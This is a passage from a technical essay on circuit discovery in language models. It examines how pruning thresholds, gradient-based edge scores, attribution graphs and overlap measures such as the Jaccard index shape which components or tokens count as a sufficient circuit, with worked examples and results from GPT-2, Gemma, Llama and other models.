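The cut-off limits only the loss at each step, so small losses can accumulate. Suppose a, b and c in the three-token table are edges, the measure is the share recovered, and the cut-off is 0.35. If the algorithm visits b first, removing it lowers the share from 1.00 to 0.70, and removing a then lowers it to 0.45. Both losses, 0.30 and 0.25, are below the cut-off. The algorithm keeps c and returns {c}. If the algorithm visits a first, it removes only a and returns {b, c}, which recovers 0.90.

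The final circuit therefore needs its own sufficiency test. The experimenter could also compare the total share with θ at every step. This would guarantee a sufficient set, but the set would still depend on the order. Either way, one pass over GPT-2 small takes 32,491 runs for each batch of prompts.

### Scoring edges with gradients

Edge attribution patching applies the gradient estimate described earlier to edges. An edge's score is the change in the sending component's output between the clean and corrupted prompts, multiplied by the slope of the logit difference with respect to the receiving component's input. With several prompt pairs, the experimenter can average the absolute scores so that positive effects on some prompts don't cancel negative effects on others, as Kramár and colleagues explain for components.

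The estimate assumes that the effect is linear, which is often false for attention. When a single key changes, the query's attention weight on that token follows an S-shaped curve. If the token's matching score is 6 above the alternatives on the clean prompt and 6 below them on the corrupted one, the attention weight drops from 0.998 to 0.002. But the slope at the clean end is only about 0.0025, so the estimated change is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, and an edge that redirects nearly all of the head's attention appears to have almost no effect.

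The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. In this example, five evenly spaced points give an average slope of 0.069 and an estimate of 0.83, much closer to the true change of 0.995. In practice, the experimenter mixes the two prompts' token embeddings in different proportions and runs the model forwards and backwards on each mixture, so five points take about five times as much computation as one.

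Kramár and colleagues instead recompute the attention weights exactly and use the slope only for the rest of the network, which takes less than two additional forward passes. To reduce the errors that arise when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, they also repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In the model Pythia-12B, both changes reduced the number of important components missed, and the attention correction accounted for most of the improvement.

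To turn the scores into a circuit, the experimenter sorts the edges by absolute score, keeps the top ones and deletes any that no longer lie on a path from input to output. This is rank-and-cut with estimated scores, so the circuit may be insufficient or contain unnecessary edges. To find a sufficient circuit, the experimenter has to vary the number of edges kept and measure the share recovered each time.

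Another approach is to learn which edges to keep, as in *Finding Transformer Circuits With Edge Pruning* (2024). Each edge has a number that controls how much of its clean value passes through, and gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the output with few edges. The resulting circuits in GPT-2 have less than half as many edges as those from earlier methods. Because the edges are adjusted together, the search can account for combinations of edges that individual scores miss, but it requires a training run.

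*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its method uses edge attribution patching to narrow the graph of GPT-2 small, then learns which remaining edges to keep. It was 46% faster than the baseline algorithms, with no reported loss of faithfulness. The main risk is that the first step discards an important edge, which the second step cannot recover.

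On current benchmarks, gradient scores and learned masks outperform one-by-one pruning. Syed and colleagues found in 2023 that edge attribution patching (EAP) recovered known circuits better than ACDC. On MIB, the 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, gradient scores and learned masks located circuits best, and EAP-IG generally did better than plain EAP. MIB combines results over a range of circuit sizes, so a high score does not show that a method finds the smallest set at a particular threshold.

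All these circuits may include more of the network than necessary because a head or MLP block is a large unit. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) prune at several levels of detail, down to individual neurons, and find that many neurons are irrelevant even inside components that coarser methods rate as important.

### The smallest sets measured so far

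Oskin searched for very small sets at this finer level. His components are individual neurons in the MLP blocks and channels of the attention heads, where a channel is one of the numbers a head outputs. A model with the GPT-2 small design has 46,080 of these components. For one prediction, he kept a set of components at the position where the model predicts the next token and zeroed all the others at that position. Every other position ran normally.

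A set counted as sufficient if the model still ranked the original token first. This test does not measure the token's margin over the others, so a set did not have to recover any minimum share of the original margin.

The search has three stages.

1. Rank the components by their direct contribution to the token's logit. Start with the shortest list from the top whose removal from the intact model changes the prediction. If no such list exists, start with the components that make up 90% of the net contribution.
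2. Keep only this set and run the model. If the token no longer comes first, find the member whose contribution has fallen furthest below normal and add the components that usually drive it. Repeat until the token comes first again.
3. Test the removal of each member, and drop as many of the least important ones as the set can lose. Repeat until the set cannot lose any single member.

The result is an irreducible set, so Oskin treats its size as an upper bound on the smallest set's size. The following table gives the results for nine of his 18 models. The last two columns show how often the same number of components reproduced the token when they were the highest contributors and when they were chosen at random.

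| Model | Predictions tried | Sets found | Median size | Highest contributors | Random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small design, trained by Oskin | 150 | 115 | 8 | 7% | 0% |
| The same design with logical set operations as neurons | 150 | 101 | 21 | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 150 | 131 | 6 | 1% | 0% |
| OPT, 125 million | 150 | 141 | 16 | 7% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 150 | 134 | 2 | 22% | 0% |
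| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 150 | 60 | 6 | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 150 | 65 | 3 | 12% | 0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 60 | 47 | 2 | 21% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60 | 32 | 2 | 22% | 0% |

Across all 18 models, the median set size ranged from 2 to 21 components, excluding predictions that the token embedding alone reproduced. The largest model had 630,784 components. The components with the highest direct contributions usually failed to reproduce the prediction, so direct contribution is a poor guide to whether a component belongs in a small sufficient set.

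The medians also leave out predictions for which the search found no set before the second stage used up its allotted rounds. In Llama-3.2 1B and the two smaller Qwen models, the search failed on more than half of the predictions. The median of 6 for Llama-3.2 1B describes only 60 of 150 predictions, and if the other 90 need larger sets, the typical size is larger than 6. Oskin describes such failures in a 24-layer model as a minority, but in Qwen2.5 0.5B, the only 24-layer model he lists, the search succeeded on 71 of 150 predictions.

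In the failed searches on the first model in the table, the second stage had built sets averaging 489 components, and as large as 962, without recovering the token. Oskin takes this as evidence that adding components isn't enough to pass the test. That seems right, but the failures also suggest that the very small sets come from the predictions that are easiest to reproduce.

The random control also does not show that the set found is specific to the token the model chose. There are about 5 × 10³² ways to choose eight components from 46,080, and random sets fail because few of these are sufficient. The search, however, uses the known answer at every step. A better control would run the same search for tokens the model did not predict. If it found equally small sets for them, we would learn little about the prediction from the sufficiency of the original set.

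Oskin tested whether the sets promote the same token regardless of context. He kept each set in a context where the intact model predicts a different token. The original token ranked first in only 7% of cases, and in 89% the model produced neither token. The sets therefore depend on the inputs they receive.

Many of these inputs come from outside the set. In one published example, 18 components are enough for the model to predict "have". Seven of them are attention channels that bring in information from other positions, where the whole network is still running. Oskin therefore claims only that these components need to be active at one position. A circuit that carries information all the way from the prompt would be larger.

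The sets are not unique either. When Oskin started the search from random components, it found a sufficient set on 85% of predictions, compared with 89% for the usual start, and the median size was the same. For the same prediction, with the prompt and model fixed, the two sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.31. This is far above the 0.0004 expected for random sets of the same sizes, but a fifth of the pairs shared no members.

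### Attribution graphs

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a small set of them can still be hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, instead builds graphs from learned features. The features come from a transcoder, a separate network trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. In the paper's version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. When these features replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts.

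To study a particular prompt more accurately, they add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The rebuilt model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The input to each feature's activation function becomes a sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and errors. These contributions are the edge weights of an attribution graph.

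Matching the output on one prompt does not guarantee that the rebuilt model works the same way as the original. The graph also omits whatever determined the attention weights. In the running example, it could show "Mary" being carried to the final "to", but not why the head attended to "Mary" instead of "John", and choosing between the two names is the main thing the task requires.

A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in five steps before a person inspects it.

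1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total weight arriving at the same node. Each node's incoming weights then add up to 1.
2. Put these normalised weights in a matrix A, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. Calculate B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
3. For each node, add up its entries in B for the output tokens, weighted by the probabilities of those tokens. The sum is the node's influence.
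4. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the fewest whose influence adds up to the chosen share of the total, by default about 80%.
5. Score each remaining edge by its normalised weight multiplied by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the edges that make up about 98% of the total.

The matrix B = A + A² + A³ + … adds up all the paths between two nodes. The entries of A are the direct edges, A² adds up all two-edge paths, and so on, with the weights along each path multiplied together. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2026) derives the same formula for graphs used to edit facts stored in language models. In a graph without loops, the sum is finite because the number of nodes limits the length of a path.

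Suppose an output receives +4 from feature G and −1 from feature F. G receives 3 from token b and 1 from F, and F receives 1 from each of the tokens a and b. The normalised weights into the output are 0.8 for G and 0.2 for F. F also supplies a quarter of G's input, so F's total influence on the output is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

| Node | Direct influence | Influence through other nodes | Total influence | Running share of the total |
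|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 36% |
| b | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73% |
| F | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 91% |
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% |

The smallest set of nodes that reaches 80% is G, b and F. The pseudocode in *Circuit Tracing* keeps nodes only while the running share is at most 80%, so it would keep G and b and stop at 73%. This one-node difference hardly matters in a graph with hundreds of nodes.

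Ameisen and colleagues call their 80% and 98% thresholds arbitrary. They picked the values by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graph small enough to read. The documentation for the circuit-tracer library, on PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists the same values as defaults (0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges), along with default limits of 7,500 features and ten output tokens. On a prompt with more than 7,500 active features, the library applies the 80% threshold to a graph that already omits some of them.

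The same cut-offs can shrink graphs by very different amounts. In the language models, pruning typically reduced the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the 80% and 98% cut-offs to an image generator, after merging nodes that represent the same feature at different positions. Pruning then reduced the nodes by a factor of only 2.4 and the edges by a factor of ten.

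### A share of the scores is not a share of the effect

Ameisen and colleagues say the default pruning reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%, but that figure is a share of the influence scores. They calculate it without replacing the pruned nodes and running the model, so a graph that keeps 80% of the influence may recover much more or much less than 80% of the output.

One reason is that the scores ignore signs. In the worked example, F lowers the output by 1 directly and raises it by 1 through G. Removing F while G stays active doesn't change the output, even though F has 18% of the total influence. Oskin measured how much ignoring signs can matter when he ranked components by their direct contributions. In his model with the GPT-2 small design, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net contribution to a typical prediction, but 90% of the absolute contributions took 23,971.

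Interactions between components cause a second problem, which affects exact scores as well as estimates. Under leave-one-out scoring, a component's score is the share of the output that disappears when the experimenter replaces only that component. Two interchangeable components, like "burgers" and "fries", therefore score 0% each, while two jointly required ones, like "hot" and "dog", score 100% each. The scores add up to 0% in the first case and 200% in the second. Dividing by the total gives each required component 50%, but keeping only one of them recovers none of the output.

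A third component makes the mismatch harder to notice. In the invented cases below, the output is 10 when all components are kept and 0 when all are replaced.

| How the output arises | Components kept | Share of all scores | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B gives 9, and C adds 1 | C | 100% | 10% |
| Either A or B gives 9, and C adds 1 | A | 0% | 90% |
| A and B together give 5, and C adds 5 | A | 33% | 0% |
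| A and B together give 5, and C adds 5 | C | 33% | 50% |
| A and B together give 5, and C adds 5 | A and C | 67% | 50% |

Attribution graphs have a similar problem with required pairs, although they don't use leave-one-out scores for their edges. A transcoder feature becomes active only if its input exceeds a minimum value. Suppose that minimum is 1.0 and two earlier features contribute 0.6 each. Each edge receives half of the credit, but removing either earlier feature leaves an input of only 0.6, so the transcoder feature switches off.

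Oskin's measurements show that the mismatch is large. His direct contributions add up exactly to the part of the logit that the components supply, so removing the strongest components should lower the logit by the sum of their contributions. The logit fell by only 42% to 50% of that amount, because the remaining components changed their outputs. In GPT-2, the components behind 90% of the net contribution reproduced the model's prediction in only half of the cases when he zeroed the others at that position. His search found much smaller sets that reproduced it, although he did not require them to cover any particular share of the contributions.

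Ameisen and colleagues also tested their influence scores by removing every feature, one at a time, on 20 prompts. Influence predicted the resulting change in the output better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. The estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that influence helps identify important single features, but it does not show how much of the output a whole pruned graph would recover.

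### What patching adds

Patching replaces these estimates with measurements. Kramár and colleagues patch components in order of gradient score, starting with the highest, which exposes components whose scores were too high. This takes far fewer runs than patching everything, because researchers usually want only the few largest effects.

The ranking can still place an important component so low that nobody patches it. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to estimate how large any missed effect could be. These tests can also reveal redundancy, where two components can replace each other and patching either one alone misses their effect. If each remaining component has a one-in-two chance of being in a subset, about a quarter of the subsets contain both components, and patching those subsets shows the effect.

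Patching one component at a time gives exact leave-one-out scores, so it doesn't solve the problem in the table above. Claiming that a set is sufficient still requires testing the whole set together.

For attribution graphs, the experimenter must also decide what to do with the transcoder's errors, which are nodes in the graph but have no explanation. If the experimenter leaves them all in place, as Mazur and colleagues do when pruning, the features are sufficient only together with the errors. Similarly, Wang's 26 heads were sufficient only with the MLP blocks intact.

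Interventions on features can be difficult to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when they hold attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph, since the graph uses the same weights. The more informative test is whether the change continues through later features to the output. Setting a feature to zero often did not change the output much, so they had to push it to a negative multiple of its normal value. For example, when the model completes the acronym "DAG", one group of features promotes an "A" in the middle. Suppressing this group at the normal strength had only a minor effect, but suppressing it five times as strongly clearly changed the output. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanism incompletely.

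Another practical obstacle is that a corrupted prompt is often hard to construct for a real failure, as Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. In their sample from GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, the inputs averaged 12,374 tokens, and changing one name would not produce a matching prompt without the error. They therefore keep the prompt and attribute the logit difference between the wrong token and a token that would have corrected the model's response. This worked for only 17% of the GAIA2 failures and 41% of those on a mathematics benchmark, because many failures had no single token that met their criteria. The method gives scores for the input and the hidden states without a second prompt, but a sufficiency test would still need replacement values for everything outside the chosen set.

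## How the threshold changes the set

Raising the threshold can enlarge a sufficient set if the experimenter takes every set from the top of one ranking, or replace it with a different set if the experimenter searches again at each threshold.

### Nested sets and fresh searches

In rank-and-cut, the experimenter ranks the tokens or components once and takes more of the list when the threshold is higher. The resulting sets are nested, meaning that raising the threshold can only add members. Running a fresh search at each threshold may also remove some. The following table compares the two methods on the three-token example, where a recovers 0.60 alone, and b and c recover 0.45 each and 0.90 together.

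| Threshold | Cut from one ranking | Smallest set, searched afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | a | a |
| 0.65 | a, b | any two of the three |
| 0.80 | a, b, c | b, c |
| 0.95 | a, b, c | a, b, c |

When the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the smallest set changes completely, with a Jaccard index of 0, and token a returns at 0.95. The model's response to each combination of tokens stays the same. The ranked sets look more stable, but only because token a is ranked first and no threshold can remove it.

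When one set contains another, their Jaccard index is the smaller size divided by the larger. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, sorted the sparse-autoencoder features of a GPT-2 small model by their absolute attribution scores on the indirect-object task. The top 48 features accounted for 50% of the total score, the top 193 for 80% and the top 343 for 90%. The first two sets have a Jaccard index of 48/193, or 0.25, even though the second contains every feature in the first.

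When a method learns a mask, changing the threshold requires another training run, which may keep different edges. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, the experimenter chooses the minimum fraction of edges to remove, then trains a mask to preserve the output as closely as possible.

Two kinds of cut-off applied to the same scores can give two sets, neither of which contains the other. Tan and colleagues describe two ways to prune the edges of an attribution graph. One keeps every edge above a fixed value. The other keeps the strongest edges between each pair of layers until they account for a fixed share of that pair's total, 85% in their experiments. Suppose the edges between one pair of layers have strengths of 10, 5 and 1, and those between another pair have strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. A fixed cut-off of 0.9 keeps three edges from the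 first pair and one from the second, while the 85% rule keeps two from each. Each method keeps four edges, but only three of them are the same.

### Logits or probabilities

Whether a set meets a given threshold also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. In the earlier example, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" was 4.0 with everything kept, −1.0 with everything replaced and 3.0 with only S kept, so S recovered 80% of the effect. Suppose the experimenter instead measures the probability of "Mary" when "Mary" and "John" are the only options. A logit difference of d gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so the three values become 0.982, 0.269 and 0.953. S now recovers (0.953 − 0.269)/(0.982 − 0.269), or about 96%. At θ = 0.9, S is therefore sufficient on the probability scale but not on the logit scale.

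| Logit difference | Share recovered, logits | Two-way probability | Share recovered, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0.269 | 0% |
| 0 | 20% | 0.500 | 32% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.731 | 65% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.881 | 86% |
| 3 | 80% | 0.953 | 96% |
| 4 | 100% | 0.982 | 100% |

To recover 80% of the effect in probability, a set needs a logit difference of only about 1.65, which is 53% of the effect in logits. But the same percentage can also be harder to reach in probability than in logits. If replacing everything gave a logit difference of −4.0, as a corrupted prompt with the names swapped might, a set that gave −1.0 would recover 38% of the effect in logits but only 26% in probability. Probabilities change fastest when the two names are about equally likely, so the same change in logits has less effect on probability far from that point.

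A third option is to check only whether the circuit chooses the same token as the full model. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, call this hard faithfulness. They consider it closer to the model's behaviour than soft faithfulness, which divides the circuit's score by the full model's. An average hard faithfulness of 0.8 means the circuit kept the model's answer on four prompts out of five. Like other measures that count decisions, it ignores the margin by which the chosen token beats the alternatives.

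### One graph, many cut-offs

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) tested how much an attribution graph depends on its hand-picked pruning thresholds, using 50 prompts with Gemma-2-2B and 20 with Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts were short factual completions, such as capitals, arithmetic and trivia. For each prompt, Parekh built one attribution graph and pruned it repeatedly with different pairs of node and edge thresholds. Only the thresholds changed, so any difference between a prompt's pruned graphs came from them.

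Across nine pairs of thresholds, the mean Jaccard index between the edges of two pruned graphs was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Two graphs of the same size with an index of 1/3 share half their edges. However, a 100-edge graph contained entirely in a 300-edge graph also has an index of 1/3, so part of the difference between the pruned graphs may be due to size alone.

Parekh also chose the nine pairs to produce different graphs. For example, thresholds of 0.6 for nodes and 0.99 for edges keep few nodes but most of the edges between them, while 0.9 and 0.95 do the opposite. The low overlap shows how much the thresholds can matter, but two researchers using more conventional settings would probably get graphs that overlap more.

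*CIRCUS* crosses the thresholds in this way to find edges that survive all of them. Each edge's stability score is the fraction of pruned graphs that contain it. Core edges appear in every pruned graph and together form the consensus circuit. Contingent edges appear in at least half of the graphs but not all, and Parekh suggests reporting them as alternative pathways. Edges that appear in fewer than half count as noise.

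If the pruned graphs are nested, the edges common to all of them are the edges of the smallest graph, so the consensus adds nothing. Parekh confirmed this with the threshold pairs (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99), for which the consensus was identical to one of the three graphs on all 70 prompts. Parekh describes that graph as the tightest in one section and the loosest in another, but it must be the tightest, because that is the smallest. With the nine crossed pairs, the consensus matched a single graph on only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the 20 Llama prompts.

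One of the other analyses may also have the nesting problem. It used a five-by-five grid of node and edge thresholds, which includes a pair that is strictest for both. If the graph from that pair lies inside the other 24, it is the consensus. Edges that survived all 25 settings had about 70 times the mean influence of those that survived only one, but this is expected because the pruning selects edges for their influence.

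The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union, which contains every edge that appears in any pruned graph. They retained 81% of the influence for Gemma and 89% for Llama. Parekh's term for this measure is "influence retained", and it is the sum of the absolute edge weights in the circuit divided by the sum for the full graph. Parekh acknowledges that it is not a causal measure. Like other shares of influence, it therefore does not show how much of the output the circuit recovers.

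Some of the influence figures are also hard to reconcile. A random selection of edges from the union, equal in number to the consensus, should have about a fortieth of the union's total weight. Yet the consensus scored higher than such selections on only 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts. Either the comparison used a different measure or the sizes varied widely between prompts. In an appendix, the core edges have 78% of the influence and the contingent edges 45%, which cannot be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100%.

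Activation patching gave better evidence. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the values of selected nodes with their values from a second prompt that had a different answer, then measured how far the logits moved towards that answer.

| Nodes patched | Mean shift | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 | 57% |
| Same number, chosen at random | 6.8 | 20% |
| Same number, matched on influence | 1.6 | 5% |
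| All nodes in the union (the ceiling) | 34.2 | 100% |

The consensus nodes matter more than either control group. If influence were a good guide to a node's effect, the matched nodes should have come close to the consensus nodes, but they did worse than random ones. This suggests that stability across thresholds reflects something that influence alone does not, and it is another reason to doubt influence retained as a measure of sufficiency. The 57% is relative to the effect of patching the union, which may be smaller than the full difference between the two prompts, so it is not the share of that difference recovered. In a separate approximate test with three settings, an edge's stability had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of removing it.

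### Keeping a fixed share of the tokens

An experimenter can also fix the size of the set and measure how well the model performs with it. In *FRUGALPROMPT*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) shortened prompts to reduce the cost of running language models. They ranked the tokens of each input and kept only the top 80%, 60% or 50%, in their original order. They tested five models, including Llama-3 8B and 70B and OpenAI's o3-mini. The scores used for ranking came from much smaller BERT-type encoders, so they are only estimates of which tokens matter to the tested models.

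The effect of removing the same share of tokens depended heavily on the task. With GlobEnc, one of the two ranking methods, keeping half the tokens reduced o3-mini's accuracy only from 95.7% to 93.2% on film reviews, but from 96.1% to 33.2% on school mathematics problems. Half of a review is therefore usually enough to judge whether it is positive, while half of a mathematics problem usually lacks a number or relation needed to solve it.

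Raiyan and colleagues also kept random tokens and the lowest-ranked tokens. The table below gives o3-mini's accuracy with their other ranking method, DecompX.

| Task and tokens kept | 80% kept | 60% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, highest-ranked | 84.2% | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Reviews, random | 94.2% | 90.1% | 89.3% |
| Reviews, lowest-ranked | 85.7% | 75.5% | 69.6% |
| Mathematics, highest-ranked | 85.0% | 67.9% | 53.3% |
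| Mathematics, random | 38.1% | 11.4% | 1.1% |
| Mathematics, lowest-ranked | 4.5% | 2.1% | 1.4% |

The ranking is very useful on mathematics. On the reviews, the highest-ranked tokens did worse than the lowest-ranked ones at every size, and both did worse than random tokens. Guessing gives 50%, so the 64.1% result recovers only 31% of the gap between guessing and the full prompt. A set taken from a bad ranking can therefore be large and still insufficient, even when a random set of the same size is nearly sufficient.

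Raiyan and his co-authors suspect that the models did well on random tokens because they had seen the benchmark answers in training. A simpler explanation for the reviews is that each one usually states its opinion several times, so a random half of its tokens will nearly always contain some of it, as in the OR cases described earlier.

They also derive an upper limit on the harm from deleting q tokens:

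harm ≤ C × (sum of the deleted tokens' scores) + γ × q(q − 1)/2

Here C is a constant that links a token's score to the harm from deleting it alone, and γ caps the extra harm from deleting two tokens together. The second term grows with the number of pairs, so deleting 100 tokens can add as much as 4,950γ. So even if every deleted token has a score near zero, the limit is useful only when interactions between tokens are very weak, which is not the case for the classifier that needs both "hot" and "dog".

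A small number of tokens can also matter a lot. Tan and colleagues studied language-model errors and found that masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough to turn the model away from its wrong token.

### Size against share

Any single cut-off is partly arbitrary, so a researcher can report how the share recovered changes with the size of the set. Elimadi's comparison of two GPT-2 small models shows why this helps. One model had received additional ordinary training and the other adversarial training, in which small worst-case changes to the token embeddings make prediction harder. Both solved more than 99% of the indirect-object prompts. Elimadi ranked their edges with EAP-IG and recorded the first circuit size that reached each share.

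| Training | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 512 edges | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial | 1,000 edges | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the model with ordinary training has the smaller circuit. At 95%, its circuit is eight times larger than the other model's and includes about half of the model's 32,491 edges. If a paper used only one of these thresholds, its conclusion about which model is simpler would depend on the choice.

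The advantage of adversarial training at 90% and 95% seems solid. It appeared in all six adversarially trained models and again with a second training corpus. The evidence for the reversal at 70% is much weaker, because with the second corpus the adversarially trained model had the smaller circuit at 70% too. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, each roughly double the last, so a gap of one step may be small, and circuits recorded as the same size may actually differ. Elimadi also regards circuits below 85% as too incomplete to count, which is itself a choice of threshold.

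In MIB, Mueller and colleagues summarise the curve with two scores, so that the choice of cut-off does not decide which circuit-finding method scores best. They measure the share recovered at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The area under the curve measures how well the circuits perform the task, and the area between the curve and 1 measures how closely they match the full model.

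The area under the curve can hide where two models' curves cross, which is the informative part of the comparison. In Elimadi's experiment, the area was 0.87 for ordinary training and 0.60 for adversarial training. This favours the ordinarily trained model, although it needed eight times as many edges to reach 95%. The adversarially trained model reached 95% with only 6% of its edges. Unless its share fell sharply as more edges were added, an area as low as 0.60 means that the calculation gave small circuits most of the weight, as a logarithmic size axis does.

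MIB uses the plain proportion of edges, which has the opposite effect. Circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the area, and those with less than 1% account for a hundredth of it. Suppose one method recovers nothing with 0.5% of the edges and everything from 1% upwards, while another recovers nothing with 2% and everything from 5% upwards. Their distances from the full model would be about 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. The fivefold difference in size barely affects these distances, although it matters most to someone looking for a minimal set.

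The size axis also needs a unit. In MIB, including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges, so circuits built from whole components start at a disadvantage. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, scoring components gave a distance of 0.38 from the full model, while scoring edges with the same kind of gradient estimate gave 0.03. Haklay and colleagues count the same edge separately at each token position, so a circuit can include an edge only at the positions where it matters. In both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, such circuits became faithful at much smaller sizes. The curves therefore depend on the search method and the unit as well as the model.

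A random baseline at each size shows how much of the curve comes from size alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets with the same number of edges, and every circuit ranks above all 100. This is a weak test, as it was with Oskin's random sets, but a circuit that failed it would be uninformative.

Averaging over prompts can produce a misleading curve. Suppose one prompt needs 100 edges and another needs 1,000, and each recovers nothing with fewer. At every size in between, the average share recovered is 0.5, as if the circuit half worked on both prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* recommends separate curves for prompts that the model answers correctly and incorrectly, since a good average can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. It also advises researchers to fix the sizes before the final evaluation, so that they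 can't pick the most flattering one afterwards, and to include an empty circuit as a control.

Even a good curve does not show which members the sets contain. In the three-token example, the best sets of one, two and three tokens recover 0.60, 0.90 and 1.00, but these numbers do not show that token a drops out of the second set and returns in the third. A researcher can show this by listing the members with the range of thresholds over which they stay the same. Here {a} is the only smallest set for thresholds above 0.45 and up to 0.60, and {b, c} is the only one above 0.70 and up to 0.90. For thresholds above 0.60 and up to 0.70, any two tokens are enough.

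## Whether the sets stay the same across prompts

A set that is sufficient on one prompt may not be sufficient on another. The prompts can differ in several ways, shown here for the running example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Names and things | Tom and Alice instead of John and Mary, "a book" instead of "a drink" |
| Wording | "After John and Mary went to the store" |
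| Template | "When Mary and John went to the store", with the answer now first |
| Sample of prompts | Another 100 sentences from the same generator |
| Output measured | The logit of "Mary" minus that of "the" instead of "John" |

Changing the names doesn't change the task, so the set should probably stay the same with the new names substituted, although GPT-2 small's trouble with "the keys" shows that harmless-looking substitutions can matter. A new template may require a different procedure, since a model that picks the later of two names fails when the answer comes first. A new sample of prompts matters only for circuits averaged over many prompts. Changing the output changes what is being explained, even if the prompt stays the same. For example, if the output is "Mary" minus "the", components that favour names in general no longer cancel out.

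The set can also change when the prompt stays the same. Oskin's two searches on the same prediction gave sets with an average Jaccard index of 0.31, and changing the pruning thresholds in *CIRCUS* gave an index of about a third. An index of 0.3 between two prompts would therefore be weak evidence that the prompt made any difference.

### Matching tokens by role

To compare sets of tokens, the experimenter needs a rule for which tokens correspond. Suppose the set for the running example contains "Mary", the second "John" and the final "to", and the set for the prompt "Then, Tom and Alice went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" contains "Alice", the second "Tom" and the final "to". If tokens are matched by spelling, the sets share only "to" out of five distinct words, which gives an index of 0.2. If they are matched by position, the sets share nothing, because the first has positions 4, 10 and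 14 and the second has 5, 11 and 15. If they are matched by role, the sets are identical, because each contains the name that appears once, the second occurrence of the repeated name and the final "to".

Haklay and colleagues count an edge separately at each token position and use a schema to match positions across prompts. The schema divides every prompt in a dataset into spans of one or more tokens with the same role, such as "indirect object" or "second mention of the subject". An edge runs from a component at one span to a component at another, so one circuit can cover prompts of different lengths. A language model can write the schema and apply it, which saves the researcher from labelling the prompts by hand.

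The choice of roles affects the result. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", suppose the set is again "Mary", the second "John" and the final "to". If the roles are grammatical, "Mary" is still the indirect object, and the set's index with the original set is 1. If the roles include "first name" and "second name", "Mary" has changed roles, and the index is 2/4. Some wordings also have no token for a role, such as when the drink is mentioned earlier in the sentence and the last clause refers to it as "it".

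Components are easier to match, because head 9 in layer 9, for example, is the same part of the network on every prompt. But if the comparison ignores token positions, the head counts as unchanged even when it attends to a different word.

### Overlap and chance

If two sets of five have three members in common, each shares 60% of its members with the other. Their Jaccard index is lower, at 3/7 or about 0.43, because it divides the three shared members by the seven distinct members across both sets. For two sets of equal size, a Jaccard index of J means that they share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their members, so an index of 0.8 means that they share about 89%.

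Whether a given Jaccard similarity (shared members divided by total distinct members) is impressive or meaningless depends on the number of candidates. Two sets of five that share three members have a similarity of 3/7, or 0.43. Two sets of five drawn at random from 100 tokens would share only 0.25 members on average, and about one pair in 1,700 would share three or more. But two sets of 12 drawn at random from 20 tokens would share 7.2 members on average, which gives 7.2/16.8, also 0.43.

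| Members in each set | Candidates | Expected number shared | Index expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
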